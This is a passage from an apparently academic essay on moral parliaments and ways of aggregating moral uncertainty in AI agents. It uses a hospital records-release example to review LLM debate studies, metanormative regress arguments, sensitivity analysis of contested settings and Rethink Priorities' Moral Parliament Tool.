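- Give essential workers extra points, with reassessment and withdrawal as in the first rule.

Zohny ran the debate with two panels that shared four members.

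| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and withdraw | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and withdraw | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Never withdraw |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | Absent |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | Absent |
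| Deontologist | Absent | Never withdraw |
| Legal arbiter | Absent | Lottery for ties |

The lottery rule won by four votes to two both times. Zohny concludes that the perspectives on a panel can materially change the outcome, but here they changed only which members supported the winning rule. According to the abstract, four continuing members changed their final positions, but the votes show three. Each panel debated once, at a setting that makes the model's answers vary between runs, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

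The consequentialist's change of vote is the most interesting. On the first panel, it argued that withdrawing ventilators would save six to nine more people than the static rules. On the second, after the legal arbiter warned that withdrawal might breach the right to life, it calculated that lost public trust, lawsuits and harm to staff outweighed the extra survivors. A good consequentialist should count those effects, so the debate may have corrected an oversight. But Zohny gave the personas no retrieval system for looking up evidence, so the model supplied the figures itself, and a consequentialist on a real hospital ethics committee would want to know their source.

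Each persona had one vote, which is like giving each a credence of one sixth, although the nurse and the lawyer don't represent moral theories. If the designer had given the consequentialist 55% of the votes, the first panel would have adopted withdrawal and the second the lottery, so replacing two minor members would have changed the policy.

Some debate systems use a judge instead of a vote. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, let the user choose the judge's ethical framework. Whenever one agent challenges another's belief, the judge, a separate model, gives each side a score:

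score = *w*_L × logic score + *w*_E × ethics score.

The two weights add up to 1. A side wins the exchange if it leads by at least a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the judge leaves the point unresolved. The user picks one of eight systems of logic and one of six systems of ethics.

In one experiment, an empiricist and a supernaturalist debated whether free will exists, with ten debates for each type of judge. The empiricist did better when the judge considered only logic or balanced logic with deontology. When the judge considered only deontology, the supernaturalist did better with similar arguments. Free will isn't primarily a moral question, so deontology is an odd standard for settling it, but the experiment shows that a user can reverse the result of a debate without changing the debaters. If a hospital agent relied on such a judge, the welfare theorist and the rights theorist would each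 want to choose the judge's ethics system.

In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a system for policymakers that assembles a group of stakeholders, each with a demographic identity and an ethical framework, and runs a formal debate among them. A participant who doesn't answer an objection concedes it. The system then reports on the proposals under several value systems. If the participants don't converge, it reports the disagreement as a result, with each side's reasons, rather than forcing a verdict. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no measurements of how well this works, and they warn users not to treat the debate as a consultation with the population.

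An honest report of disagreement may be more useful to a human policymaker than an artificial consensus, but it is less helpful to an agent that has to respond to a request. If the hospital agent reports that its delegates disagree and withholds the records in the meantime, refusal becomes the disagreement point, which favours the rights delegates. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also note that later stages can't recover a perspective missing from the group. Unless the user specifies the participants, a language model proposes which identities and values to include.

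None of these three panels gives its members credences and then acts on the result. *Automated Parliaments* comes closer to Newberry and Ord's design, but the debate it describes is still a proposal.

### Drift and speaking order

ADEPT runs all its personas on one model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that a model's moral judgements can change when it talks with copies of itself, even when nobody assigns it a side. Six models rated harmful acts that would benefit more people, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model did this alone and then in discussion with one or two copies of itself, over six rounds.

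In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to save five, models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups than alone. The odds of a higher rating were an estimated 1.8 times as great, or about that, in a group. Gemma 3's ratings shifted the most, and GPT-4.1's shifted only in groups of three. The groups' ratings didn't change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch. Human groups show a similar shift toward accepting harm, which recent research attributes to closer attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found a different pattern in the models, some of which simply became more willing to break moral rules.

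The copies had no theory to defend, and a delegate told to defend patients' rights might be less likely to yield. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest testing groups whose members start from assigned positions. But if rights delegates do yield during debate, the hospital agent will act as if it had less confidence in rights than the 0.45 credence still in its settings.

The order in which models speak also affects the outcome. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes when it answered at the same time as its opponent, but it often followed the previous speaker when they took turns. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended in agreement within one round when Claude went first, compared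 with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

GPT-4.1 was also more lenient than Claude before any debate, finding the person telling the story blameless in about 80% of disputes, compared with about 55% for Claude. In some three-way debates, GPT-4.1 pulled more than 70% of the verdicts towards "blameless" by speaking first, but the effect disappeared if Claude spoke second. Listing the speakers alphabetically would therefore have made the panel harsher than listing them in reverse. Sachdeva and van Nuenen caution that newer models, which reason before they answer, may behave differently.

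### Can a model represent one theory?

A parliament also needs delegates who understand their theories. *MoReBench* (2025) grades how well language models reason within an assigned ethical theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on act utilitarianism, but only 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on the contractarianism of David Gauthier, who based morality on agreements between self-interested people. Some of this gap may come from differences in the grading rubrics. It is harder to explain the differences between models this way, since on virtue ethics alone Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. Changing the model could therefore weaken a theory's case in debate even if the theory kept the same number of delegates.

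Models may also apply a theory inconsistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models four scenarios, with three differently worded prompts for each theory. They translated the answers into formal logic and found conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs of deontological answers and 7 of 36 pairs of utilitarian ones. (They give the utilitarian average as 22%, but their figures for each scenario imply 19%.) The worst case was a scenario about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband, where 7 of 9 pairs of deontological answers conflicted.

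These figures probably overstate the problem for a parliament. The prompts never named the theory, and in the dementia scenario one was based on a duty to tell the truth and another on a duty to protect the vulnerable. A model that applied the duty in each prompt would contradict itself. A designer could prevent this by telling the deontological delegate which duty comes first, but deontologists disagree about that, so she would have to take a side.

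Researchers have also tried to adjust the models internally. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) reports that some models' representations of moral theories are "insufficient or systematically skewed" compared with a pooled consensus, and adjusts those representations to bring them closer to the consensus. This could repair a badly trained delegate, but it could also make a delegate for an unpopular theory more conventional, so that the majority view influences the parliament twice.

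Another technique adds a "steering vector" to a model's internal activity to push its answers a particular way. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tests vectors built from the difference between a model's activity when told to reason as a Kantian or a utilitarian and its activity under a neutral instruction. It finds that the vectors for the two theories are interchangeable, so a designer who created delegates this way might end up with a Kantian and a utilitarian that are much the same.

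Evidence on these questions is still limited. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. Only 13 tested whether users could steer a model towards a different moral outlook, and 28 tested whether its judgements were consistent.

### Visible settings and hidden ones

A moral disagreement can move into a setting that people can inspect, such as the hospital agent's credence of 0.45 in the rights theory, the priority ranking in the planning system, or the ethics system of Giovannelli and Kent's judge. Two developers may well repeat their original dispute when they argue about the setting, but they know they disagree, and each can read the setting and see what happens when they change it.

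The way an agent trades one moral theory off against another can also be hidden in its training or prompt. *Where Paths Split* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model percentage weights for deontology and utilitarianism and tells it to settle close cases in favour of the theory with the higher weight. The percentages look like credences, but the prompt doesn't specify how to compare a broken promise with a loss of welfare, or what counts as a close case. The model has to fill these gaps from its training, so two models could treat the same 45% differently, and nobody could find the exchange rate by reading the prompt. Baum and Slavkovik had this kind of opacity in mind when they objected to relocating moral questions. Giovannelli and Kent admit that even setting their judge's ethics weight to zero doesn't remove the values the model learned in training.

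In these hidden cases, nobody chose the speaking order or the range of *X* for moral reasons, so people haven't carried their moral disagreement into the procedure. But the choice still favours one side, and so settles part of the question before anyone has disagreed about it. Once the setting is published and people learn its effect, the disagreement returns. Someone who thinks the Reddit panel blames too quickly will want GPT-4.1 to speak first, and someone who thinks it too lenient will want Claude to.

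Some hidden choices are much easier to expose than others. *Automated Parliaments* includes its table of example scores, so a utilitarian can find the 0.7 for eating meat and object to it. It is harder to find what a language model learned about rights from its training text, because no single entry contains it.

### What a log would have to record

Suppose a patient asks why the hospital agent released her records. She could learn very little from a log of the final vote alone. She would need to see the request, the options the delegates considered, and any other agenda items they could have traded votes on. The log should also give each theory's credence and the source of that credence, the voting rule, and what would have happened without a deal. If the agent uses variance voting, the log should include each theory's *σ*, a single number, because the agent divides by it to compare the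 theories' scores.

When the delegates are language models, the log must include the full prompts, the exact model version and the speaking order. Zohny's system already saves every prompt, speech and vote. Recording each delegate's evaluation before and after it hears the others would also help. If a rights delegate rates release at 1 out of 7 before the debate and 4 afterwards, someone can look for the argument that changed the rating. If that argument relied on a figure, such as the number of lives the research would save, the log should show where the figure came from, because a mistaken forecast requires a different correction from a change in how the delegate understands rights.

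However, a transcript may not reveal why a delegate drifted. Keshmirian and colleagues checked whether their models' arguments had the features that predict a utilitarian shift in people, such as emotional language and a focus on harm. Those features didn't explain the shift in the models. Someone reading the transcript could therefore see that a delegate had drifted but be misled by its speeches about why.

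The log also has to include requests that never reached the parliament, because an agent may not notice that a request raises a moral question. If it mistakes the research group's request for a routine file transfer, it will release the records without consulting any delegates. In nearly all the evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one paper made models find those facts in a raw stream of information.

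## What to do when the aggregation rule is itself in dispute

A patient who reads the hospital agent's log can see which aggregation rule the agent used when it released her records. She may ask the developer why the agent uses that rule, and the developer may not be sure it is the right one. In the original two-option case, the agent refuses the research group's request under MEC and grants it under My Favourite Theory. Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.6 that MEC is the correct rule and 0.4 that My Favourite Theory is. The developer turned to aggregation rules because she was uncertain about moral theories, so she seems to need a further rule now that she is uncertain about the rules. She could follow whichever rule she finds more credible, or she could average the rules' scores. But she may also be unsure which of those to do, and the same problem could repeat without end.

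The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. A regress can be objectionable in itself or expose some other fault in a theory. Here the fault would be that the developer never reaches the decision she wanted the rule for.

The regress is the most general form of the relocation charge. Each earlier objection concerned one setting, and a designer could sometimes answer it by adding an option or fixing a timetable in advance. The regress applies to every setting, including any she adds in reply, so no improvement in the design can remove it. But it establishes less than the earlier objections, because it shows only that people can always find something further to disagree about, not that they will divide over it as they did over welfare and rights.

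### When the rules' scores converge

Each further level of dispute about rules might matter less than the one before. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney considers a theorem by Philip Trammell the most promising argument for this. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the scores different rules give an option get closer together at each higher level and approach a single number.

In an illustration that is not Trammell's, an agent has a credence of 0.7 in an averaging rule, which weights scores by credence, and 0.3 in a cautious rule, which shifts some of the weight to the lower score. An option scores 8 under the averaging rule and 2 under the cautious rule. The agent then applies both rules to these two scores. The averaging rule uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2. The cautious rule uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4. The results still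 differ, and the agent can apply both rules to them again, as many times as it likes.

| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.66 | 5.12 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 5.498 | 5.336 | 0.162 |

The gap shrinks to 30% of its previous size each round, and both scores approach about 5.43. They never quite meet, but the agent can calculate the limit directly. The averaging rule's share of the final score, *w*, must stay the same after another round, so *w* = 0.7*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*). This gives *w* = 4/7 and a limit of (4/7 × 8) + (3/7 × 2) = 38/7.

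The illustration meets the conditions of Trammell's main theorem:

- The agent takes only finitely many rules seriously. Here there are two.
- Each rule gives every option a score, whatever scores it receives from the level below. Any two numbers have a weighted average.
- Small changes in the scores a rule receives produce only small changes in the score it gives.
- Each rule compromises, giving a score strictly between the lowest and highest scores from the level below unless those are equal. Both rules here do so because all their weights are positive.
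- The correct rule is the same at every level. This is why the agent can keep using the same rules and credences.

Because every rule produces a compromise, the highest score falls at each level and the lowest score rises. The range between them could still converge to a width above zero, but the condition about small changes prevents that. Trammell can drop both this condition and the assumption that the correct rule stays the same, but the series may then have to continue beyond every finite level.

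The theorem also needs all the scores to be numbers on one scale. Trammell meets this requirement by defining a rule's score for an option as how choiceworthy the option would be for someone certain of that rule. That definition doesn't give a designer a way to convert the scores of two actual rules. Suppose a rival option scores 5.5 on both rules, so it beats the 5.43 in the illustration. If a point on the cautious rule were worth only half as much, the original option would win by 5 to about 4.3. The designer must again choose an exchange rate, this time between rules instead of theories.

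Many familiar rules, such as maximin, don't compromise between the scores they combine. Trammell considers an option with a 99% chance of scoring 1 and a 1% chance of scoring 0, and an alternative that is certain to score 0.0001. The agent has 0.99 credence in averaging and 0.01 in maximin. Maximin scores the first option at 0 at every level, which lowers the averaging rule's score by 1% each time. By the 917th level that score is below 0.0001, and the agent should take the almost worthless alternative. A rule with 1% credence then determines the choice, which is fanaticism at a higher level. If the agent also has some credence in a rule that always takes the highest possible score, the range of scores never shrinks.

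Trammell replies that the scores can still converge if we keep reaching levels at which every rule compromises. But someone who takes maximin seriously at one level has no obvious reason to dismiss it at another. Tarsney adds that My Favourite Theory, like maximin, doesn't compromise, and that a reasoner might take infinitely many rules seriously.

Convergence can also leave a sharp disagreement unresolved. In the hospital case, taking the scores as they stand, MEC gives release −16.9, while My Favourite Theory gives it +2, its score on the more credible moral theory. One level up, My Favourite Theory repeats the score from whichever rule is more credible. With the developer's 0.6 credence in MEC, both scores approach −11.5 and the agent refuses. If her credence in My Favourite Theory were above 0.5, both would approach +2 and the agent would release the records. Two developers with credences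 of 0.49 and 0.51 in MEC could therefore each continue up the levels until the scores converge and still build agents that do opposite things.

### Acting before the doubts run out

Sepielli doesn't require a single final score. The rules at higher levels may never settle whether to do A or B, but they may all rule out C and D. The hospital developer can be unsure about rules at every level and still be certain that the agent shouldn't post the records online with the patients' names attached. That gives her some guidance, although it doesn't help her choose between releasing the records to researchers and refusing.

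Rules at different levels could also conflict. MEC might recommend one act while the best response to doubts about MEC might be another, so it seems unclear which act is rational. Sepielli accepts that each level has its own correct answer, but argues that the conflict can't trouble the person deciding. If she is certain of a rule, she can act on it without consulting a higher one. If she is uncertain of it, it can't guide her, so she can only follow the higher one.

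The problem also arises outside ethics. Sepielli imagines a one-in-a-thousand chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a device costing $1 million that would deflect it. Everyone agrees that we should build the device, but people can doubt any particular rule for handling such risks, and then doubt the rule for handling that doubt. Someone who rejects moral parliaments because of the regress should therefore have the same worry about ordinary decisions under risk. This is a good reply to a critic who thinks only moral uncertainty starts a regress, but it doesn't stop the regress in either case.

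In practice, people stop looking for further rules. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli distinguishes conscious uncertainty, which leaves a person without direction, from the background uncertainty she has about almost everything. A guitarist who wouldn't bet her life on the names of the strings can still play a chord without thinking about them. A person needs a rule only for her conscious doubts, and these soon run out.

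The best objection to settling the dispute with a higher rule comes from Sepielli himself. In his example, a doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child. After some coffee or a rousing song, she feels confident and writes the prescription, though the child is no safer than before. Sepielli concludes that higher rules postpone moral recklessness without eliminating it. Postponing it is still better, because someone who has compared several rules gives some weight to each one that might be correct, while someone who acts on the first rule she thinks of ignores the rest.

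An AI agent makes the doctor's problem worse because a program acts on whatever rules its developer wrote, even if she still had many doubts when she stopped writing. Its running smoothly is not evidence that she stopped in the right place.

### Stopping at one principle

Tarsney thinks the regress rests on the mistaken assumption that a principle binds only people who are certain of it or who have dealt with their doubts using a higher principle. A reasonable person will have some doubt at every level, so under that assumption it would never be rational for her to do anything, even if she could reason instantly and without limit. Tarsney finds this absurd and concludes that at least one principle must apply to people whatever they believe about it.

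Tarsney's candidate is the enkratic principle, which requires a person to respond appropriately to her beliefs about what she has reason to do. He formulates it as MEC to make the discussion concrete. Under this principle, the developer's doubts about welfare and rights count because they are doubts about her reasons for releasing the records. Her 0.4 credence in My Favourite Theory doesn't count, because it is a belief about what is rational. The regress stops after one step, and the agent refuses.

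Tarsney argues that any general theory of rationality has to apply even to people who reject it. This is his reply to the objection that it may seem arbitrary to consider doubts about ethics but not doubts about rationality. If the theory applied only to people who accepted it, believing an act to be rational would make it rational, and the belief would have nothing to be right or wrong about. The reply is strong, and it works against anyone who thinks a rule applies only to people who agree with it.

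The principle is less useful for choosing a rule, because people can accept it and still disagree about how to formulate it. Tarsney calls MEC a "plain-vanilla example" and leans towards a version based on stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance rules out an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one. In the two-option hospital case, release has a 55% chance of scoring 2, which refusal can't score, but only refusal is certain to score at least 0. Neither option rules out the other, so both are permissible, whereas MEC requires refusal. Tarsney argues that the two versions usually agree closely in realistic conditions, where people are also uncertain about much else. Both versions require the theories' scores to share a scale, and Tarsney, like MacAskill and colleagues, would handle an unknown exchange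 rate by dividing credence among the possible rates.

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, likewise holds that the correct aggregation rule applies even to people who doubt it, so there is no need to aggregate the rules. Russell also gives a reason to doubt that a higher rule is neutral. In the paper's example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or gamble it on a coin toss for a mug worth 96. She is equally unsure between expected utility, which values the gamble at 48, and a risk-averse rule that squares the probability and so values it at 24. An oracle offers to tell her which rule is correct before she chooses.

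| | Expected utility | Risk-averse rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Both rules rank asking the oracle below gambling straight away, so averaging them can't change that. Asking ranks lower because each rule's evaluation includes what Rita would do if the oracle told her the other rule was correct. Russell suggests counting each rule's evaluation only for the cases in which that rule is correct. Asking the oracle then scores 48 if expected utility is correct and 32 if the risk-averse rule is, an average of 40, which beats the other options. But if Rita should ask, both original rules are wrong. The rule that combines them is a third competing rule, and supporters of the original two have no reason to treat it as impartial.

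A drawback of Russell's suggestion is that, if risk aversion might be rational, an agent that always wants to know which rule is correct will sometimes have to refuse free factual information, such as how a coin landed. Russell doesn't know whether it is better to sometimes refuse factual information or information about which rule is correct.

The obvious complaint about Russell's view is that telling the developer to follow the correct rule doesn't help if she can't identify it. Russell accepts that we often can't know what we should do, and denies that a theory has to guarantee that we can. Russell may be right about rationality, but the developer still can't use the theory to decide which rule to program.

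### Refusing to take the first step

Some philosophers hold that moral uncertainty doesn't change what a person ought to do, a view often called normative externalism. If releasing the records is right, the developer should have the agent release them, however confident she is in the rights theory. This view avoids the regress by rejecting the assumption that starts it, which is that what a person ought to do depends on her moral uncertainty.

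In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares two cooks. Carla is about to add syrup to a cake for a fundraiser, and there is a small chance that the bottle contains arsenic. Martha wants a steak and is correctly almost sure that eating meat is permissible. Carla would do wrong to use the syrup even if it turned out to be harmless. Weatherson thinks Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak, although she too could have avoided the risk.

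Weatherson tests the opposite view by stating it as the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong over one that is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of this principle and almost certain that eating meat is permissible. She can infer that eating meat is wrong for her because it might be wrong, so she can't coherently remain almost certain that it is permissible. The usual response is to call taking the risk irrational instead of wrong. That removes the incoherence but introduces a second standard that people can be uncertain about, which is how the regress starts. Weatherson also finds it implausible that Martha would be irrational to eat meat.

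Other externalists attack the comparison between moral and factual uncertainty that was used to argue for MEC. Hedden (2016) observes that people can in principle work out moral truths, unlike some facts, so moral ignorance is arguably no excuse. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that if people should hedge against moral risk, then anyone convinced of a false moral view would have an excuse for acting on it. Sepielli (2017) replies that the probability of a moral claim matters, not how strongly the person believes it, so a fanatic's confidence would be no excuse.

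Tarsney's main objection to externalism is a case from Abelard Podgorski. A person thinks two moral theories are equally likely to be true. She can take a safe option worth 0 or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes. On the first theory, outcome 1 is worth +1 and outcome 2 is worth −2. On the second theory, the values are reversed. The risky option has an expected value of −0.5 on both theories, so an externalist must tell her to take the safe option whichever theory is true. But she also knows that outcome 1 will occur if the first theory is true and outcome 2 if the second is. The risky option is therefore certain to be worth +1, and the externalist has told her to choose an option she correctly knows is worse.

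Tarsney considers this almost decisive. An externalist could reply that the case is contrived, since moral truths are hardly ever evidence of how a gamble will turn out. This reply would save externalism as a working policy but not as a general theory.

If two developers who disagree about ethics both accept externalism, they return to their original dispute, and neither will see a reason to assign seats in the moral parliament. They can agree completely about how much moral uncertainty matters and still be unable to build anything together.

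### One agent's doubts and many people's disagreements

Trammell, Tarsney and Russell all ask what one person should do given her own doubts. *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process* (1972) separates three questions about the rule a society uses to choose its rule: what would justify the decisions, which rule a given person should support, and which rule people are likely to agree on. Answering one needn't answer the others. For example, a developer may have an excellent reason to support MEC and still find that none of her users will accept it.

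Convergence by repeated averaging works differently between people than between one agent's rules, because a person bargaining with others can gain by giving their scores little weight, while nobody gains when a rule does so. Suppose one developer scores an option at 8 and another scores it at 2. In each round, the first gives 0.3 of the weight to her colleague's latest figure, and the second gives 0.4 to hers. They end up at the same 5.43 as before. But if the first developer gives her colleague a weight of only 0.1, the result rises to 6.8, which changes the decision if both score the alternative at 6. The theorem also doesn't require either of them to give the other any weight.

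Accepting the same stopping point doesn't guarantee agreement either. Suppose the developer and a patient both accept the enkratic principle, formulate it as MEC and accept the scores in the hospital case. The developer's credence in the welfare theory is 0.55, so she concludes that the agent should refuse to release the records. A patient whose credence is 0.97 gets a total of 1.94 − 1.2 = 0.74 for release, so she concludes that the agent should release them. Each has responded rationally to her own beliefs, but the principle doesn't settle whose beliefs an agent that serves both of them should act on.

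A designer who must choose one rule for many users therefore can't justify it to them by saying that she no longer has doubts, because a user who stopped at My Favourite Theory can say the same. She may be right that MEC is correct whatever anyone thinks of it, but a user can believe that about his own rule too. Playing safe doesn't help much either. Weatherson notes that legislators rarely have a morally safe option, because a ban interferes with people's freedom. A designer is in a similar position, since a rule that leads to refusal may harm future patients' health and one that leads to release may betray present patients.

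She could require every user to agree to the rule. That respects everyone's judgement, but if the agent refuses requests until they agree, any user who wants refusal can keep it in place by withholding agreement, as the rights delegates could when refusal was the default.

Her other option is to justify the rule in a different way. People sometimes accept a decision made under a rule they think is mistaken, because they had a fair say in choosing the rule or can get it changed later. A welfare theorist and a rights theorist could both accept a rule for those reasons. They would have to settle what counts as a fair say, and they may disagree about that too. But that question is about authority over other people, and theories of how one person should handle her own doubts were never meant to answer it.

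For some decisions, the designer doesn't have to choose a single rule. The hospital agent could apply each patient's preferred rule to her own records, which comes close to asking for her consent. It can't do the same with the screening programme, because the hospital must fund it for everyone or no one.

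## Checking how much disagreement is left

When users disagree about credences, exchange rates and rules, a designer can find out which of those disagreements affect what the agent does by running the same decision with different settings and seeing whether the result changes. Social scientists do something similar in multiverse analysis. They rerun an analysis under every defensible combination of choices about the data and the statistical model, and check whether the finding holds up.

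For a moral parliament, the procedure has four steps:

1. List every setting that someone could reasonably contest. These include the theories with seats, their credences, the exchange rate, the rule, the disagreement point, whether lotteries count as options, and what else is on the agenda.
2. Write down the range of values that reasonable people would defend for each setting, with their reasons.
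3. Run the decision under combinations of these values and record every option that wins at least once.
4. If more than one option survives, find out whether people's preferred settings follow from their moral views.

The list is hard to write because designers overlook choices they never consciously made. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to three case studies in computational social science, reports that software defaults had often determined such choices, including what to do with models that failed to converge on an answer. In a parliament of language models, the speaking order could easily be such a default.

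The second step needs reasons because a designer could otherwise keep or drop whatever values she liked. Mathematical proofs can sometimes supply those reasons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) surveys work on combining people's feedback to train AI, including proofs that some methods violate properties most people would want. A designer can use such a proof to exclude a method without testing it on any cases, if her users want the property too.

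### One case under several constitutions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's choice between two favourites and a compromise is a good test case. The table multiplies their scores by ten and adds a poor fourth option, D.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

D drops out because B scores higher on both theories. As before, MEC and the Nash rule from (0, 0) both choose B whenever the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

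Suppose Ana's credence in theory 1 is 0.35 and Ben's is 0.65, so that she favours theory 2 and he favours theory 1. Each builds an agent with their own credences. These are the results under several rules and settings:

| Rule and settings | Ana's agent | Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | C | A |
| MEC, scores as they stand | B | B |
| MEC, theory 2's points count double | C | B |
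| MEC, theory 2's points count half | B | A |
| Nash rule from (0, 0) | B | B |
| Nash rule from a random dictator, lotteries allowed | B (73%) or C (27%) | B (73%) or A (27%) |
| Nash rule from a random dictator, no lotteries | B | B |

Ana and Ben disagree about ethics, but under three of these seven constitutions they build agents that do exactly the same thing. Neither agent ever chooses D.

The designer has to vary the settings together. With a credence of 0.5, B wins under MEC as long as a point on theory 2 is worth between 0.43 and 2.33 points on theory 1. Doubling theory 2's points therefore doesn't change the winner at that credence, but at Ana's credence it gives C 13 points and B 11.55. A designer who tested the exchange rate only at 0.5 would miss this. B wins for both Ana and Ben only if the rate is between about 0.80 and 1.26.

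An option that nobody would choose can also affect the result if it is the default. If D is what happens when the delegates fail to agree, the Nash rule still picks B for both Ana and Ben. But at a credence of 0.8, the chance of A in the lottery it picks falls from 33% to 19%. The designer can therefore remove D from the list of options, but must still count it as a possible disagreement point.

This agreement depends on B being a good compromise. If B scores only 4 on each theory, MEC doesn't pick it at any credence, because A or C always has an expected score of at least 5. Ana's agent then chooses C and Ben's chooses A, just as under My Favourite Theory. At equal credence and without lotteries, the Nash rule still picks B, because A and C each leave one theory with no gain. If lotteries are allowed, the Nash rule no longer picks B, because a coin toss between A and C has an expected score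 of 5 on each theory.

More generally, if a compromise scores *h* on both theories, MEC picks it at credences between 1 − *h*/10 and *h*/10. MEC picks a compromise worth 9 at any credence from 0.1 to 0.9, one worth 6 only from 0.4 to 0.6, and one worth less than 5 never. How far a parliament narrows a dispute therefore depends on whether a good compromise exists. Finding one may require expertise in the subject of the dispute, such as hospitals, but not in bargaining theory.

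In the hospital case, asking the patients for consent is an unusually good compromise. Two developers with credences of 0.4 and 0.9 in the welfare theory would both choose it under MEC if a point on the rights theory is worth between about 0.05 and 1.2 points on the welfare theory. The top of that range is 26 times the bottom, compared with only 1.6 times for Ana and Ben. The developers can therefore probably stop arguing about the exchange rate, but if they use the Nash rule, they still have to argue about the default.

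### How often the settings matter

An agent makes many decisions, so its designer also needs to know how often a contested setting changes the result. For their study of compromise, Moore and colleagues counted how often the proposal with the largest sum of benefits differs from the one with the largest Nash product. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the two proposals differed in 162 of 19,657 choices, or 0.8%. When the benefits could be any number from 1 to 101, they differed about 17% of the time.

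Both tests used the same rules, so the difference comes entirely from the choices that Moore and colleagues generated. A designer who tests her agent on invented cases can therefore unintentionally make a disputed setting look trivial or important. She would do better to use a sample of the requests the agent actually receives. Even then, a setting that affects a low percentage of requests could be a serious problem. If it affects only one request in a thousand, but that request is for every patient's records, the patients will still want to dispute it.

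### Whether people choose settings for moral reasons

The fourth step requires evidence about people. Ana has a reason to say that theory 2's points should count double, since her agent would then choose C, but she may also sincerely believe it. To find out how much the result influences her, the designer could ask her to choose an exchange rate both before and after she learns what each rate leads to.

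Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a survey that could check how much disagreement is left about rules. Participants would say which rule they find fairest and which gives a decision the most democratic legitimacy. They would also rank the rules' recommendations without knowing which rule produced which. If welfare theorists and rights theorists call the same rule fair but prefer different recommendations, they could agree on the rule, although one side would often dislike what it recommends. If each group calls fair whichever rule produces the recommendations it prefers, the dispute about rules is probably the same moral dispute.

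A correlation wouldn't show whether people chose a procedure for the result it gives or because their moral theory implies it, as when a rights theorist wants a veto. The original disagreement has returned in both cases, but the designer should respond to them differently. Hiding the results may help people who choose a procedure for its result, but it won't change the mind of someone whose theory requires a veto.

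### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool makes this kind of checking practical for charitable giving. Users give seats to worldviews, choose projects and a decision rule, and see how the parliament would divide a budget. Each worldview is a set of numbers from 0 to 1 that represent how much different kinds of beneficiary matter, whether it matters that they already exist, how preventing harm compares with creating benefits, which kinds of value count, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, counts only justice and equity as valuable, and is strongly risk-averse. Kantians who think people have duties to animals would want different numbers, and users can change them.

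The tool includes 19 hypothetical projects, from global health to the arts. Each project has a scale and a set of numbers for where its benefits go. The scale is how much good the project would do if it succeeded, as judged by someone who fully valued everything it did. The tool combines these with each worldview's numbers to calculate how strongly that worldview supports each project.

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can using evidence and reasoning. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with another form of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Rethink Priorities gave two thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarian and the rest to worldviews further from standard utilitarianism.

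The survey left a lot for the designers to decide. Like the survey of philosophers, it didn't show how sure people were of their views. Rethink Priorities also represented people who mainly care about the treatment of animals by giving many seats to egalitarianism, which was not one of the survey's named categories. That choice suggests that a survey can't settle the seats without further moral judgement.

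The parliament then divided money among nine projects, three each on global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly towards catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Several areas, with little for standard global health projects |
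| Moral Marketplace | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Nearly the same as Moral Marketplace |

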